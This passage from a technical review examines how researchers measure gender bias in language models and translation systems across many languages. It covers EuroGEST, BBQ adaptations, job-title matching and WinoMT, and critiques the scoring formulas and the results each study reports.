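Rowe and colleagues divide by the number of tokens because the two versions may differ in length, and every extra token lowers a sentence's probability. But the division also makes the rate depend on sentence length. Suppose two sentences have ten tokens each and differ only in that the masculine adjective is twice as probable as the feminine one. The masculine version has two thirds of the pair's combined probability, but the masculine rate is only 0.517 because the division spreads the difference over ten tokens. In a five-token sentence, the same difference would give 0.535. Rowe and colleagues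 suggest interpreting the rate as the masculine version's share of the probability, but that is accurate only without the division.

When the versions differ in length, dividing the log probability by the number of tokens can reverse the result. Suppose the masculine version has five tokens and a total log probability of −15, for an average of −3. The feminine version is half as probable, with a total of about −15.7. It has six tokens because the tokeniser splits off its ending, so its average is about −2.6, which is higher. The masculine rate is then 0.40, which suggests a preference for the feminine version even though it is less probable. GEST avoided this distortion in its Slavic tests by using only pairs that differed in one token.

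### Estimating the masculine default

Rowe and colleagues' results confirm that a masculine rate of 0.5 is a poor baseline, although their paper describes it as parity. The table compares the English and Swedish results of Aya 8B, a multilingual model, on nearly the same sentences with "he said" or "she said" added. The first two rows are the published rates, and the rest are calculated from them.

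| Measure | English | Swedish |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine rate, female stereotypes | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Masculine rate, male stereotypes | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Difference | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Stereotype rate, using masculine shares | 1.33 | 1.81 |
| The same calculation, using feminine shares | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Ratio of masculine-to-feminine ratios, as in GEST | 1.76 | 2.31 |

The difference between the two groups of stereotypes is similar in the two languages, but if judged against 0.5, Aya would seem to associate even leadership and strength with women in Swedish. The wording of the added phrase can also affect the overall level of the probabilities. In French, *dit l'homme* ("the man said") shortens the article with an apostrophe, while *dit la femme* doesn't, which may make the masculine phrase less probable whatever the sentence is about.

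To allow for such effects, Rowe and colleagues estimate a default masculine rate for each model in each language by averaging the masculine rates of seven female and seven male stereotypes. They then measure a stereotype's inclination, which is how far its masculine rate is from the default in the stereotypical direction. If the default is 0.60 and "women are neat" has a masculine rate of 0.45, the inclination is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. With a baseline of 0.5, it would be only 0.05. For a male stereotype, the default is subtracted from the rate, so a rate of 0.70 for "men are leaders" would give 0.10.

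This baseline is better than 0.5, but it is calculated entirely from stereotypes. Imagine a model with a masculine rate of 0.60 for sentences with no stereotype, 0.60 on average for male stereotypes and 0.40 for female ones. The model departs from its usual rate only for female stereotypes, but its estimated default would be 0.50, and both groups would have an average inclination of 0.10. Because each group has seven stereotypes, the two averages are always equal, so the method cannot show whether a model stereotypes women more than men. First-person sentences about unstereotyped subjects would make a better baseline, although someone would have to decide which subjects have no association with gender.

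Using a single default for a whole language can also hide the difference between the two kinds of sentence. In French and Russian, the masculine rates were much higher for gendered pairs than for neutral sentences with an added phrase. Suppose those rates were 0.7 and 0.4 regardless of content. If a researcher pooled the two kinds, using ordinary averages for simplicity, a stereotype with 40% gendered pairs would average 0.52 and one with 10% would average 0.43. That gap would come only from the mix of sentences, but it would look like stereotyping.

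Another weakness of the stereotype rate is that it can rank languages differently depending on which gender's shares it uses, as the last three rows of the table show. Aya is more stereotyped in Swedish than in English when the rate uses masculine shares, but slightly less so when it uses feminine shares. This happens because the same difference produces a larger ratio when the numbers are small. Pikuliak and colleagues avoided this in GEST by dividing the masculine probability by the feminine one, which gives the same stereotype rate whichever gender is the numerator. EuroGEST kept their formula for the stereotype rate but replaced those ratios with shares, so its rates are an unreliable guide to which language has the strongest stereotypes, especially when the defaults are far apart.

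### Stereotypes across languages and model sizes

In November 2025, Rowe and colleagues published results for 24 models from six families: Qwen, Llama, EuroLLM, Salamandra, Aya and Teuken. They found 13 of the 16 stereotypes consistently across models and languages. The strongest were the stereotypes that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. The three exceptions were the stereotypes that women are weak, that men are providers and that men are sexual. The last was also an exception in GEST, where Pikuliak and colleagues suggest that models had instead learned from texts that sexualise women.

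The consistency across languages is good evidence that the scores reflect more than accidents of grammar. An awkward ending or a badly split token might distort the results in French, but it is unlikely to produce the same ranking in Finnish, where the contrast comes from an added noun. The shared English source is a more serious concern. If an English sentence about beauty happens to mention something strongly associated with women, its translations in every language will usually mention it too.

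The sentences are English in origin, but the stereotypes are less so. Pikuliak and colleagues drew on Czech research and a study of attitudes in the European Union, and the translators who wrote the sentences worked with Slovak as well as English. Rowe and colleagues still warn that the stereotypes may fit English-speaking societies best and leave out those specific to other parts of Europe. Three models designed for European languages all showed the opposite of the stereotype "men are childish" in Czech, and the opposite of "women are social" in Greek. These results could reflect cultural differences or effects of translation. SHADES is better suited to investigating this, because its contributors recorded where people recognise each stereotype and speakers could propose stereotypes from their own countries.

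Larger models had stronger stereotypes in every family. Within the Qwen family, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, inclinations grew with size for all the stereotypes except the three weak ones. Because an inclination is a difference, not a ratio, the problem with the stereotype rate can't explain this pattern. Pikuliak and colleagues had found the same trend in older English models. This is likely because larger models learn the patterns in their training text, including the stereotypes, more accurately. Qwen and Llama also had higher rates in the languages they officially support than in those they don't. A low score can therefore mean that a model handles the language poorly, so developers need to check the model's general ability before taking the score as a sign of fairness.

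Rowe and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, sometimes reduced stereotyping and sometimes increased it. In the English models that Pikuliak and colleagues tested, it increased the scores. Neither team tested the models in conversation, where instructions and safety training might have more effect than on the probability of a ready-made sentence.

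The Qwen models in EuroGEST are small by current standards, so the trend with size may not continue in the largest systems. Outsiders often can't check whether it does. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, companies that offer a model only through a chat service don't always provide the probabilities these tests require.

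## Tests of answering, writing and job matching

Users see a model's answers and documents, not the probabilities it assigns to a researcher's test sentences. Several teams have therefore tested models on tasks that resemble real use, such as answering questions, writing texts or ranking jobs. Researchers have less control over these tests. A wrong answer can come from a stereotype or from poor reading comprehension, and a page of free text contains many gendered words that have nothing to do with the person it describes.

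### Questions with too little information

Suppose a model reads that a man and a woman had interviews for a senior engineering job and both faced difficult maths questions. It is then asked who is bad at maths, and must choose "the man", "the woman" or "unknown". The correct answer is "unknown" because the text doesn't include enough information to tell. A model that keeps choosing the woman is relying on a stereotype. A second version adds a sentence identifying which candidate got every answer wrong, so researchers can check whether the model follows the facts even when they contradict the stereotype.

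Parrish, Chen and colleagues introduced this design in the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (*BBQ*, 2021), which covers nine kinds of social bias in the United States. The models they tested answered at most 67.5% of the ambiguous questions correctly, and up to 77% of the errors followed the stereotype.

Many later versions use a scoring method from KoBBQ, a Korean adaptation by Jin and colleagues. For ambiguous questions, the score is

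bias = (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all ambiguous questions

If a model answers 100 questions with 60 "unknown", 30 stereotyped and 10 counter-stereotyped choices, its accuracy is 0.60 and its bias is 0.20. At that accuracy, the bias cannot exceed 0.40, because only wrong answers can be biased. For questions with a clear answer, the bias is the model's accuracy when the facts fit the stereotype minus its accuracy when they contradict it.

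### When grammar gives the answer away

The method needs questions that fit either person equally well. Satheesh, Klug and colleagues (2025), in *GG-BBQ*, found that machine translation always turned "Who is the secretary?" into *Wer ist die Sekretärin?*, which uses the feminine form. If the choices are a man and a woman, only the woman fits. A model that picks her may simply be following German grammar, and "unknown" is no longer clearly correct. The masculine *Sekretär* would favour the man. *GG-BBQ* instead uses *Wer assistierte dem Vorstand?* ("Who assisted the executive board?"), which leaves the person's gender open.

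Other people in the story also needed a gender. "Friend" in German is either *Freund* (male) or *Freundin* (female), so Satheesh and colleagues wrote a version with each. The 50 English templates, which are texts with gaps for the two people, grew to 167. Correcting the machine translations by hand took more than 15 hours.

*Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate German version, GerBBQ+, that uses first names instead of "the man" and "the woman". GerBBQ+ leaves out 13 templates because gendered wording was too hard to avoid in them.

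A literal Spanish translation of "Who is bad at maths?" would contain the masculine adjective *malo*, so Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues (2025) instead used *¿Quién tiene problemas con las matemáticas?* ("Who has problems with maths?") in *EsBBQ and CaBBQ*. They also added the right article to each answer, as in *la mujer* and *el hombre*. In questions about other subjects, such as age, they used *persona* or wrote separate masculine and feminine versions, so that a comparison of old and young people would not also compare a man with a woman. A professional translator then produced the Catalan version.

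Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues checked the stereotypes against published sources and a public survey in Spain. They kept the original target groups in 28 of the 29 gender templates from *BBQ*, but in only 6 of the 25 nationality templates. The gender stereotypes therefore needed little adaptation, although the grammar had to change.

Korean, Basque and Turkish have no gender agreement, so adapting the test to them mainly meant dealing with cultural differences. Jin and colleagues removed or changed templates that did not suit South Korea and added new ones. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), which introduces a similar test for Bangladesh, reports that they found a machine-translated version measured bias differently from their adapted one. Saralegi and Zulaika adapted the test to Basque by hand but added no new stereotypes. *MBBQ* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) compares languages, so it keeps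 only 98 templates whose stereotypes were recognised by native speakers of English, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish.

These adaptations stop grammar from deciding the answer by removing the obligatory choice from the question. The scores can therefore show whether a model relies on stereotypes when it reads German or Spanish, but not which form it would use for a secretary of unknown gender.

### Scores in Spanish, German and other languages

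The table gives results for five of the models that Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues tested, all from early 2025 or before. Each cell shows the Spanish score and then the Catalan score, both averaged over ten kinds of bias.

| Instruction-tuned model | Accuracy, ambiguous | Bias, ambiguous | Accuracy, clear answer | Bias, clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.02 / 0.05 |
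| Gemma 3 12B | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 / 0.44 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.03 / 0.03 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.08 / 0.12 | 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| Salamandra 7B | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.30 / 0.29 | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.08 / 0.07 |

Salamandra, whose developers concentrated on Spanish and Catalan, did best when the text contained the answer and worst when it didn't. Its Spanish bias score on ambiguous questions is three times Gemma's, mainly because it hardly ever chose "unknown". The published figures imply that its wrong answers followed the stereotype less often than Gemma's, about 66% of the time compared with 74%. The score therefore depends on both how often a model guesses and how one-sided its guesses are.

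As with EuroGEST, a low bias score may only reflect poor language skills. The untuned EuroLLM 1.7B had a bias score of 0.02 on ambiguous Spanish questions, but it got only 44% of the clear ones right.

The Spanish and Catalan test is also less realistic than it looks, because the models did not write their answers. Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues compared the probabilities each model gave to eleven possible answers (the two people and nine phrases meaning "unknown") and counted the most probable as the model's choice.

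The German tests cover only gender. Satheesh and colleagues found that, on questions with words such as "man" and "woman", the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B answered 54% of the ambiguous ones correctly and had a bias of 0.43. This implies that about 96% of its errors followed the stereotype. Mistral 7B answered 63% correctly, and the implied share of stereotyped errors was 66%.

Some of the results for clear questions are hard to explain. The untuned Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of −0.82. It answered correctly about 3% of the time when the facts fitted the stereotype and 85% of the time when they contradicted it, assuming the two kinds of context were equally common. A reversed stereotype is unlikely to be the cause, because the model leaned towards the stereotype on ambiguous questions. The order of the people or answers might have influenced its choices.

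In GerBBQ+, Gnadt and colleagues found that all eight models they tested leaned toward stereotypes. GPT-4o mini got 93% of the ambiguous questions right and had a bias score of 0.06, while Claude 3 Haiku got 35% right and had a bias score of 0.11. Here too, the model with the lower bias score, GPT-4o mini, made more one-sided errors.

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested models in March 2024 and generally found the most bias in Spanish. On ambiguous questions, for instance, Zephyr 7B had bias scores of 0.085 in English, 0.123 in Dutch, 0.130 in Spanish and 0.040 in Turkish. These scores are weak evidence that grammatical gender, which Spanish has and Turkish lacks, encourages bias, because only 528 of the 10,072 questions concern gender. The rest cover subjects such as age and disability. Zephyr also understood Turkish poorly, answering 42% of the unambiguous questions correctly, compared with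 82% in English.

Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *BharatBBQ*, likewise found that bias was often stronger in Indian languages than in English. Urman, Domahidi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Representation in Large Language Models*, compared 24 open-weight models in English, German, Russian, Czech, Albanian and Serbian. Traditional stereotypes persisted with varying strength. The possible answers also included nonbinary people, and associations with them differed considerably between languages.

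### Imaginary people in German

A writing task can bring back the obligatory choice. Gnadt and colleagues asked their eight models to describe fictional people, using either the grammatically feminine *die Person* ("the person") or the masculine *der Mensch* ("the human being"). Both nouns can refer to a person of any gender.

One set of 457 prompts included a stereotyped detail, such as a job on a building site. The researchers identified the character's gender both by counting gendered words and by using the model Mistral Nemo, and accepted the result only if the two methods agreed. The character's gender matched the stereotype in 58% to 68% of the classified texts, depending on the model tested, where 50% would mean no overall tendency.

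Six other prompts contained no stereotype, and every model answered each one about 334 times. The first two columns of figures below come from the study. The last two are calculated from them, assuming that half of the texts came from prompts with each noun.

| Model | Women among the characters | Gender matches the noun | Women after *die Person* | Women after *der Mensch* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
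| Claude 3 Haiku | 93% | 53% | 96% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 77% | 98% | 44% |
| EuroLLM | 70% | 57% | 77% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 80% | 94% | 34% |
| Uncensored model | 38% | 79% | 67% | 9% |
| Sauerkraut | 29% | 56% | 35% | 23% |
| Occiglot | 29% | 66% | 45% | 13% |
| Mistral Nemo | 28% | 65% | 43% | 13% |

Four models mostly wrote about women and four mostly about men, so the results do not show a general masculine default. The noun in the prompt made a large difference for some models. On these figures, GPT-4o mini mostly described women after *die Person* and men after *der Mensch*. A researcher who tested it with only one of these nouns would have reached opposite conclusions about its preference depending on which noun they used.

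The classification may exaggerate this effect. The German pronoun for *die Person* is *sie*, which also means "she", so a program could misclassify a neutral description as one of a woman. Gnadt and colleagues checked 240 texts by hand and found the classification 95% accurate overall, so the error is probably limited, but texts with *die Person* could still be misclassified.

They also asked the models directly whether they agreed with sexist statements or disagreed with anti-sexist ones. No model did so more than 7% of the time in any category. The same models produced stereotyped characters, so direct questions are a poor substitute for looking at what a model writes.

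### Workplace conversations in French, German and Russian

*Cross-Lingual Gender Bias in LLMs through Workplace Scenario Simulations* (2025), an anonymous workshop draft, tests more practical writing. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,050 conversations about promoting an employee, introducing a mentor or nominating someone for an award. Each prompt was in English, named one of 30 occupations and asked the model to be inclusive. The promotion and award prompts used "they" for the employee, while the mentor prompt included "[He/She]".

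The researchers used a language-analysis program to count masculine and feminine forms in each conversation. The table shows the share that were masculine, averaged across the three scenarios.

| Model | French | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 60% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 59% | 55% |
| o4-mini | 58% | 59% | 59% |

The researchers interpret the masculine majority as bias because, they say, nearly all the gendered words refer to the employee. This claim is doubtful because the program also counted articles. In German, "the promotion" is feminine (*die Beförderung*) and "the contract" is masculine (*der Vertrag*), regardless of the employee's gender. The masculine share could therefore differ from 50% even if half the employees were women. This may be why the German figures for the three models are almost identical. The gap between GPT-4o and the other two models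 in French and Russian is better evidence, since all three received the same prompts and probably used many of the same ordinary nouns.

GPT-4o then judged 810 of the conversations. It rated a woman as having the greater expertise in 65% of the German conversations, 58% of the French and 54% of the Russian. If expertise usually belonged to the employee under discussion, many of those employees were women, which is hard to reconcile with the masculine word counts. In French, men held authority more often than women (38% to 29%). The researchers see a pattern of women having expertise but not authority. GPT-4o's ratings are weak evidence for this, because it was also one of the tested models and its instructions included the percentage of women in each occupation.

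### The gender of the user and the assistant

A chatbot also has to choose forms for its user and for itself. In Hebrew, "you" is *ata* to a man and *at* to a woman, and Arabic makes a similar distinction. To say "I checked" in Russian, the chatbot has to choose between the masculine *ya proveril* and the feminine *ya proverila*. "I can do it" has masculine and feminine forms in Hindi, and polite Thai sentences often end in *khrap* for a male speaker and *kha* for a female one.

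None of the tests above scores these choices. The workplace conversations could have provided some evidence, since each includes an AI assistant, but the researchers did not count the assistant's references to itself separately.

The gendered forms an assistant uses for the user and for itself need different standards. If a Hebrew user has revealed their gender, addressing them in the other form is an error. Neither form is an error when the assistant refers to itself, because it has no gender. A researcher could still record which form it uses more often for itself, and whether the form changes when the same assistant plays a lawyer or a secretary.

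### Matching job titles

Recruitment software often ranks vacancies by how well they match a person's job title. If *abogada* and *abogado*, the feminine and masculine Spanish words for "lawyer", produce different rankings, women and men with the same job may see different opportunities. This difference is closer to allocational harm than a stereotyped story is. Testing for it also avoids much of the dispute over reference standards, because a fair system would return the same ranking for both titles.

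In *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025) tested job title matching for gender bias in German, Spanish, French and Portuguese. They started with an English collection of job titles that recorded which ones match. To get masculine and feminine forms, they put each title after "He is:" and "She is:" and translated the results with Google Translate. They corrected only the Spanish translations by hand. Between 60 and 99 titles per language had separate masculine and feminine forms to use as searches.

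Five multilingual embedding models then ranked a fixed list of titles for each search. To compare the two rankings, García-Sardiña and colleagues used rank-biased overlap (RBO):

RBO = (1/*k*) × (*o*₁/1 + *o*₂/2 + … + *o*ₖ/*k*)

Here *k* is the length of the list, *o*₁ is the number of titles that the two rankings share in first place, *o*₂ is the number they share in the first two places, and so on. Suppose both searches return the same four jobs but with the first two swapped. The overlap is 0 for the first place and complete for the first two, three and four places, so the score is 0.75. Identical rankings score 1, and two unrelated orderings of the same long list score about 0.5.

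The table shows the average scores when the listed jobs had masculine titles.

| Model | German | Spanish | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5, base | 0.890 | 0.906 | 0.927 | 0.924 |
| Multilingual E5, large | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.939 | 0.924 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.913 | 0.908 | 0.927 | 0.902 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, large | 0.925 | 0.914 | 0.944 | 0.929 |
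| MiniLM | 0.910 | 0.944 | 0.945 | 0.951 |

When the listed jobs had feminine titles, 18 of the 20 scores were lower, and the base E5 model fell to 0.832 in German. MiniLM had the highest scores in most cases but was the worst on average at finding relevant jobs. A developer who chose a model by RBO alone could get equally poor results for everyone.

These averages barely reflect the top of the list, which matters most to someone looking for work. The Spanish list had about 2,600 masculine and neutral titles, and the formula gives each depth equal weight, so the first 20 depths make up less than 1% of the score. Swapping the first two jobs lowered the score by 0.25 in the list of four, but would lower it by less than 0.0004 here. The German study of occupation codes by Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter compared only the first five suggestions, which is closer to what a user would see.

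García-Sardiña and colleagues inspected the first 20 results for each form of "lawyer", the Spanish pair with the lowest score under the base E5 model. The searches for *abogado* and *abogada* had only ten results in common. Two of the results for *abogado* were junior positions, such as associate or assistant, compared with eight for *abogada*. Those eight included an internship and an associate's job, which ranked first, ahead of plain *abogado*. The feminine search also returned a town planner, though it returned a judge as well. Because this pair scored lowest, its results don't show how large the difference usually is.

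A preference for matching word forms could explain part of the gap, because *abogado* appears in many of the masculine vacancies and *abogada* does not. The Spanish results support this explanation. Masculine searches were better at finding relevant jobs among masculine titles with all five models, and feminine searches were better among feminine titles with four of the five.

In French, however, masculine searches did better with every model, even among feminine titles. This may be because the models handle feminine French titles less well, or because the uncorrected translations contain errors. Either way, a woman using the software gets worse results. A developer could remove the difference by searching with both forms of a title and averaging the scores, since *abogada* and *abogado* would then return the same list.

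## Translation tests in which the system must pick a gender

Job-matching software only has to recognise *abogada* and *abogado*, but a translation program has to choose between them. The source text doesn't always show which gender is correct. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" shows that the doctor is a woman, so a Spanish translation that begins with *El doctor* is wrong. The sentence doesn't show the nurse's gender, so *la enfermera* is a guess. To tell whether such guesses are biased, a researcher needs many of them and a reference standard.

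Studies often use "gender bias" both for getting a person's gender wrong when the source makes it clear and for favouring one gender when the source leaves it open. Only the first can be measured by counting errors, because either gender is a correct translation when the source is ambiguous. *FairTranslate* (2025), an English-French dataset, separates the two problems by labelling each sentence as ambiguous or unambiguous, but several better-known tests mix them.

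### Google Translate in 2018

In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) put 1,019 occupations into ambiguous sentences, such as one meaning "he/she is an engineer", in 12 languages, including Finnish, Turkish, Swahili and Japanese. They then translated the sentences into English with Google Translate. On average, 59% of the translations used "he", 12% used "she" and 16% used a neutral pronoun. The rest had no pronoun that the researchers' program could identify.

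Prates and colleagues counted the system as biased if it used "he" more often than men's share of each job would justify. Women's average share across the occupations was 36% in US statistics, while 12% of the translations used "she". Comparing these two figures overstates the gap, because the 12% is a share of all translations, including those with a neutral pronoun or none. Among translations with "he" or "she", 17% used "she", which is still less than half of women's share.

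Google's system had a strong masculine default but still used "she" more often for jobs that more women do. Across 22 categories of work, the figures from Prates and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.75 between the use of "she" and women's share of jobs. Google used "she" for 25% of the translations in healthcare support, where 87% of workers were women, and for 2% in architecture and engineering, where 16% were. Prates and colleagues concluded that there was no such correlation, but they compared the two overall distributions, which cannot show whether the same jobs rank high in both.

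The results varied greatly by language. "She" appeared in 34% of the translations from Finnish and Hungarian but in none from Japanese. Translations from Basque had neutral pronouns in 59% of cases and no identifiable pronoun in another 36%, probably because the Basque test sentences contained no pronoun to translate.

Prates and colleagues illustrate the bias with a Hungarian example that is not ambiguous. Google translated *ő egy ápolónő* as "she's a nurse", but the ending *nő* means "woman", so *ápolónő* means a female nurse and "she" is correct. Farkas and Németh left such words out of their later Hungarian test. If the 2018 list contained other such words, some of the Hungarian translations with "she" were not guesses.

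### WinoMT and its three measures

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) tested whether systems preserve a person's gender when the source states it. Each sentence in the test, WinoMT, mentions two people by job or role, such as a doctor and a nurse, and has a pronoun that refers to one of them. Of the 3,888 sentences, 1,826 have a masculine pronoun, 1,822 a feminine one and 240 a neutral one.

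First, the system translates every sentence. A program called fast_align then matches the English words to the translated ones, linking "the doctor" to *el doctor*, for example. Finally, a grammar program for the target language identifies the noun's gender, partly from its article in languages such as Spanish. The method needs no human translations, so researchers can easily apply it to new systems. When native speakers checked samples for every system and language, they agreed with the automatic result 87% of the time on average, and with each other 90% of the time.

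WinoMT has three measures. Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the noun has the right gender. The gender gap, Δ*G*, is the F1 score for men minus the F1 score for women:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For women, precision is the share of the system's feminine nouns that should be feminine, and recall is the share of nouns requiring a feminine form that the system made feminine. The stereotype gap, Δ*S*, is the system's performance when the person's gender fits the job's stereotype minus its performance when it doesn't. The paper describes Δ*S* as a difference in F1, but Kappl (2025) points out in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* that the published code uses accuracy.

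The table shows why one measure is not enough. Its figures assume equal numbers of men and women, half of each in stereotypical jobs, and no sentences with "they".

| Imaginary system | Accuracy | Gender gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 50% | 67 | 0 |
| Always follows the stereotype | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the pronoun | 100% | 0 | 0 |

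A system that translates every person as masculine has no stereotype gap, because it gets half the sentences right in both the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical groups. Saunders and Byrne (2020) noticed this weakness in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* and added the ratio of masculine to feminine translations, which should be close to 1.

Commercial systems showed similar patterns in 2019. Microsoft Translator had a gender gap of 0 in German but a stereotype gap of 30.2. SYSTRAN had a gender gap of 49.4 in Arabic and a stereotype gap of only 5.3, which may mean its masculine default hid its stereotypes. All four systems did better on stereotypical sentences in every language tested. Google Translate's accuracy ranged from 37.7% in Russian to 63.6% in French.

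Stanovsky and colleagues then added "pretty" before nouns referring to women and "handsome" before nouns referring to men. Google's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. The system could evidently produce many of the right forms, but a stereotyped adjective next to the noun influenced it more than a pronoun later in the sentence.

Some apparent errors come from the target language. Stanovsky and colleagues list Spanish *sastre*, "tailor", among the nouns without a feminine form, and written Hebrew normally spells the words for a male and a female baker the same way. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) notes that Spanish *víctima*, "victim", is always feminine, so a correct translation about a male victim can look like an error.

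### When the noun itself states the gender

In the English example, a system must work out whom "her" refers to in order to know the doctor's gender. The 288 sentences in Kappl's German version of WinoMT contain nouns that show gender themselves, such as *die Managerin*, "the female manager", so a system can preserve the gender without understanding the pronoun. Google Translate still translated *die Managerin* into Spanish as *el gerente*, a male manager.

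The table compares Google's accuracy in the two tests and adds GPT-4o mini, the best system in the German one.

| Target language | Google, from English (2019) | Google, from German (2025) | GPT-4o mini, from German (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 53.1% | 66.8% | 95.8% |
| French | 63.6% | 64.2% | 89.4% |
| Italian | 39.6% | 52.0% | 75.5% |
| Russian | 37.7% | 42.7% | 55.4% |
| Ukrainian | 38.4% | 46.5% | 69.6% |
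| Hebrew | 53.7% | 64.5% | 78.1% |
| Arabic | 48.5% | 55.2% | 83.3% |

Google did only slightly better in French, although the German sentences state the gender twice and the system had had about six years to improve. Kappl concludes that the problem lies in the systems' design and training data, not in ambiguous source sentences. An intermediate translation into English could also be responsible. Prates and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Google typically translated between other languages this way. If it still did so, *die Managerin* would become "the manager" before it reached Spanish, and only the pronoun would show that the manager was a woman.

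The results also understate the systems' accuracy. A translation counts as an error if the grammar program can't identify the noun's gender. Kappl found that this happened more often than in earlier work, probably because fast_align aligned German sentences poorly. An accuracy below 50% therefore doesn't mean a system did worse than guessing. The Russian figures have a further problem, because words such as *vrach*, "doctor", are grammatically masculine even when they refer to a woman.

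The stereotype gap averaged 8.5 percentage points across all systems and languages. Each gap is based on only 121 stereotypical sentences and 121 others, so for a system with an accuracy near 50%, chance alone could produce a gap of about 12 points. Amazon Translate's gap of 24.5 points in French is too large for chance to explain, but many of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

### Does the model use the pronoun?

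A system that translates every librarian as a woman will get "she" sentences about librarians right without using the pronoun. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, therefore paired WinoMT sentences that differ only in the pronoun. A pair about a librarian counts as correct only if the translation uses *la bibliotecaria* when the pronoun is "she" and *il bibliotecario* when it is "he". A system that always used the masculine or always followed the stereotype would score 0%, and one that chose at random would score 25%.

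They also replaced "he" and "she" with "they" throughout WinoMT, which turned it into a test of ambiguous sentences. They call the share of masculine nouns in these translations the model's prior bias.

They translated from English into Italian with Llama 2 and two models built from it, each with 7 billion parameters. TowerBase is Llama 2 with extra training on texts in several languages and their translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning for translation. All three are decoder-only models, like most current chatbots, in which a single network processes the prompt and generates the text that follows. Older translation systems such as mBART use one part to process the source and another to generate the translation.

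| Model | Right for men | Right for women | Both versions of a pair right | Masculine with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |
| mBART | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% | not reported |

Instruction tuning more than doubled accuracy for women but lowered it for men. It also nearly tripled the share of correct pairs, which a simple shift towards feminine forms would not do. TowerInstruct still did slightly worse on pairs than mBART, so the newer design did not guarantee better use of context. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the results may not apply to current ones.

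Manna and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. In one part of the network, attention from the Italian job title to a feminine pronoun rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the increase came with TowerBase, before the translations improved. One explanation is that TowerBase had already learned to find the pronoun and instruction tuning taught the model to use it when translating, but the evidence is only correlational.

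Some pairs fail for other reasons. The grammar program found no gender in 12.8% of TowerInstruct's translations, and a pair fails if this happens to either sentence. Italian vocabulary also causes problems, because some job titles have a different meaning in the other gender. Manna and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT translating a male housekeeper as the feminine *la governante* in September 2025. The masculine *il governante* usually means a ruler. They also report that no mechanic was ever translated as *la meccanica*, which also means mechanics, the branch of physics.

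The published accuracy figures mix the two tasks. TowerInstruct's results for men and women average 62.5%, but its overall accuracy is 58.6%. The difference matches the effect of counting all 240 original sentences with neutral pronouns as errors. A system that translated every "he" and "she" correctly but never used a neutral noun could score at most 93.8%.

### From Basque into Spanish and French

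*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* tests translation from Basque, whose pronouns don't show gender. The researchers used GPT-4o to translate WinoMT into Basque and corrected the results by hand. Sentences that differ only in "he" and "she" become identical in Basque, so they removed the duplicates, which left 1,827 ambiguous sentences. They had 15 systems translate these into Spanish and 14 into French. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the occupations, and the researchers inferred each one's gender from its article or ending.

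For each system, they calculated the correlation between the share of each occupation's translations that were feminine and women's share of that occupation in Basque employment statistics from July 2025. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.487 | 0.424 |
| NLLB-200, 3.3B | 0.440 | 0.430 |
| Latxa 3.1 70B | 0.409 | 0.352 |
| Google Translate | 0.390 | 0.359 |
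| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.215 | 0.254 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.191 | 0.166 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.158 |

Latxa is a version of Llama adapted to Basque. In every comparison, its correlation was higher than that of the Llama model of the same size. This may simply be because it processed the Basque job titles more accurately.

A high correlation can be good or bad, depending on the reference standard. By the employment standard, GPT-5 was the best system in Spanish. By the generic masculine standard, the same result could mean that it broke the rule mainly for jobs that women usually do. A low correlation could come from a system that chose almost at random, or from one that made nearly every occupation masculine, leaving little variation to correlate. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the systems that most overused the masculine for housekeepers, which suggests that a masculine default contributed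 to its low correlation.

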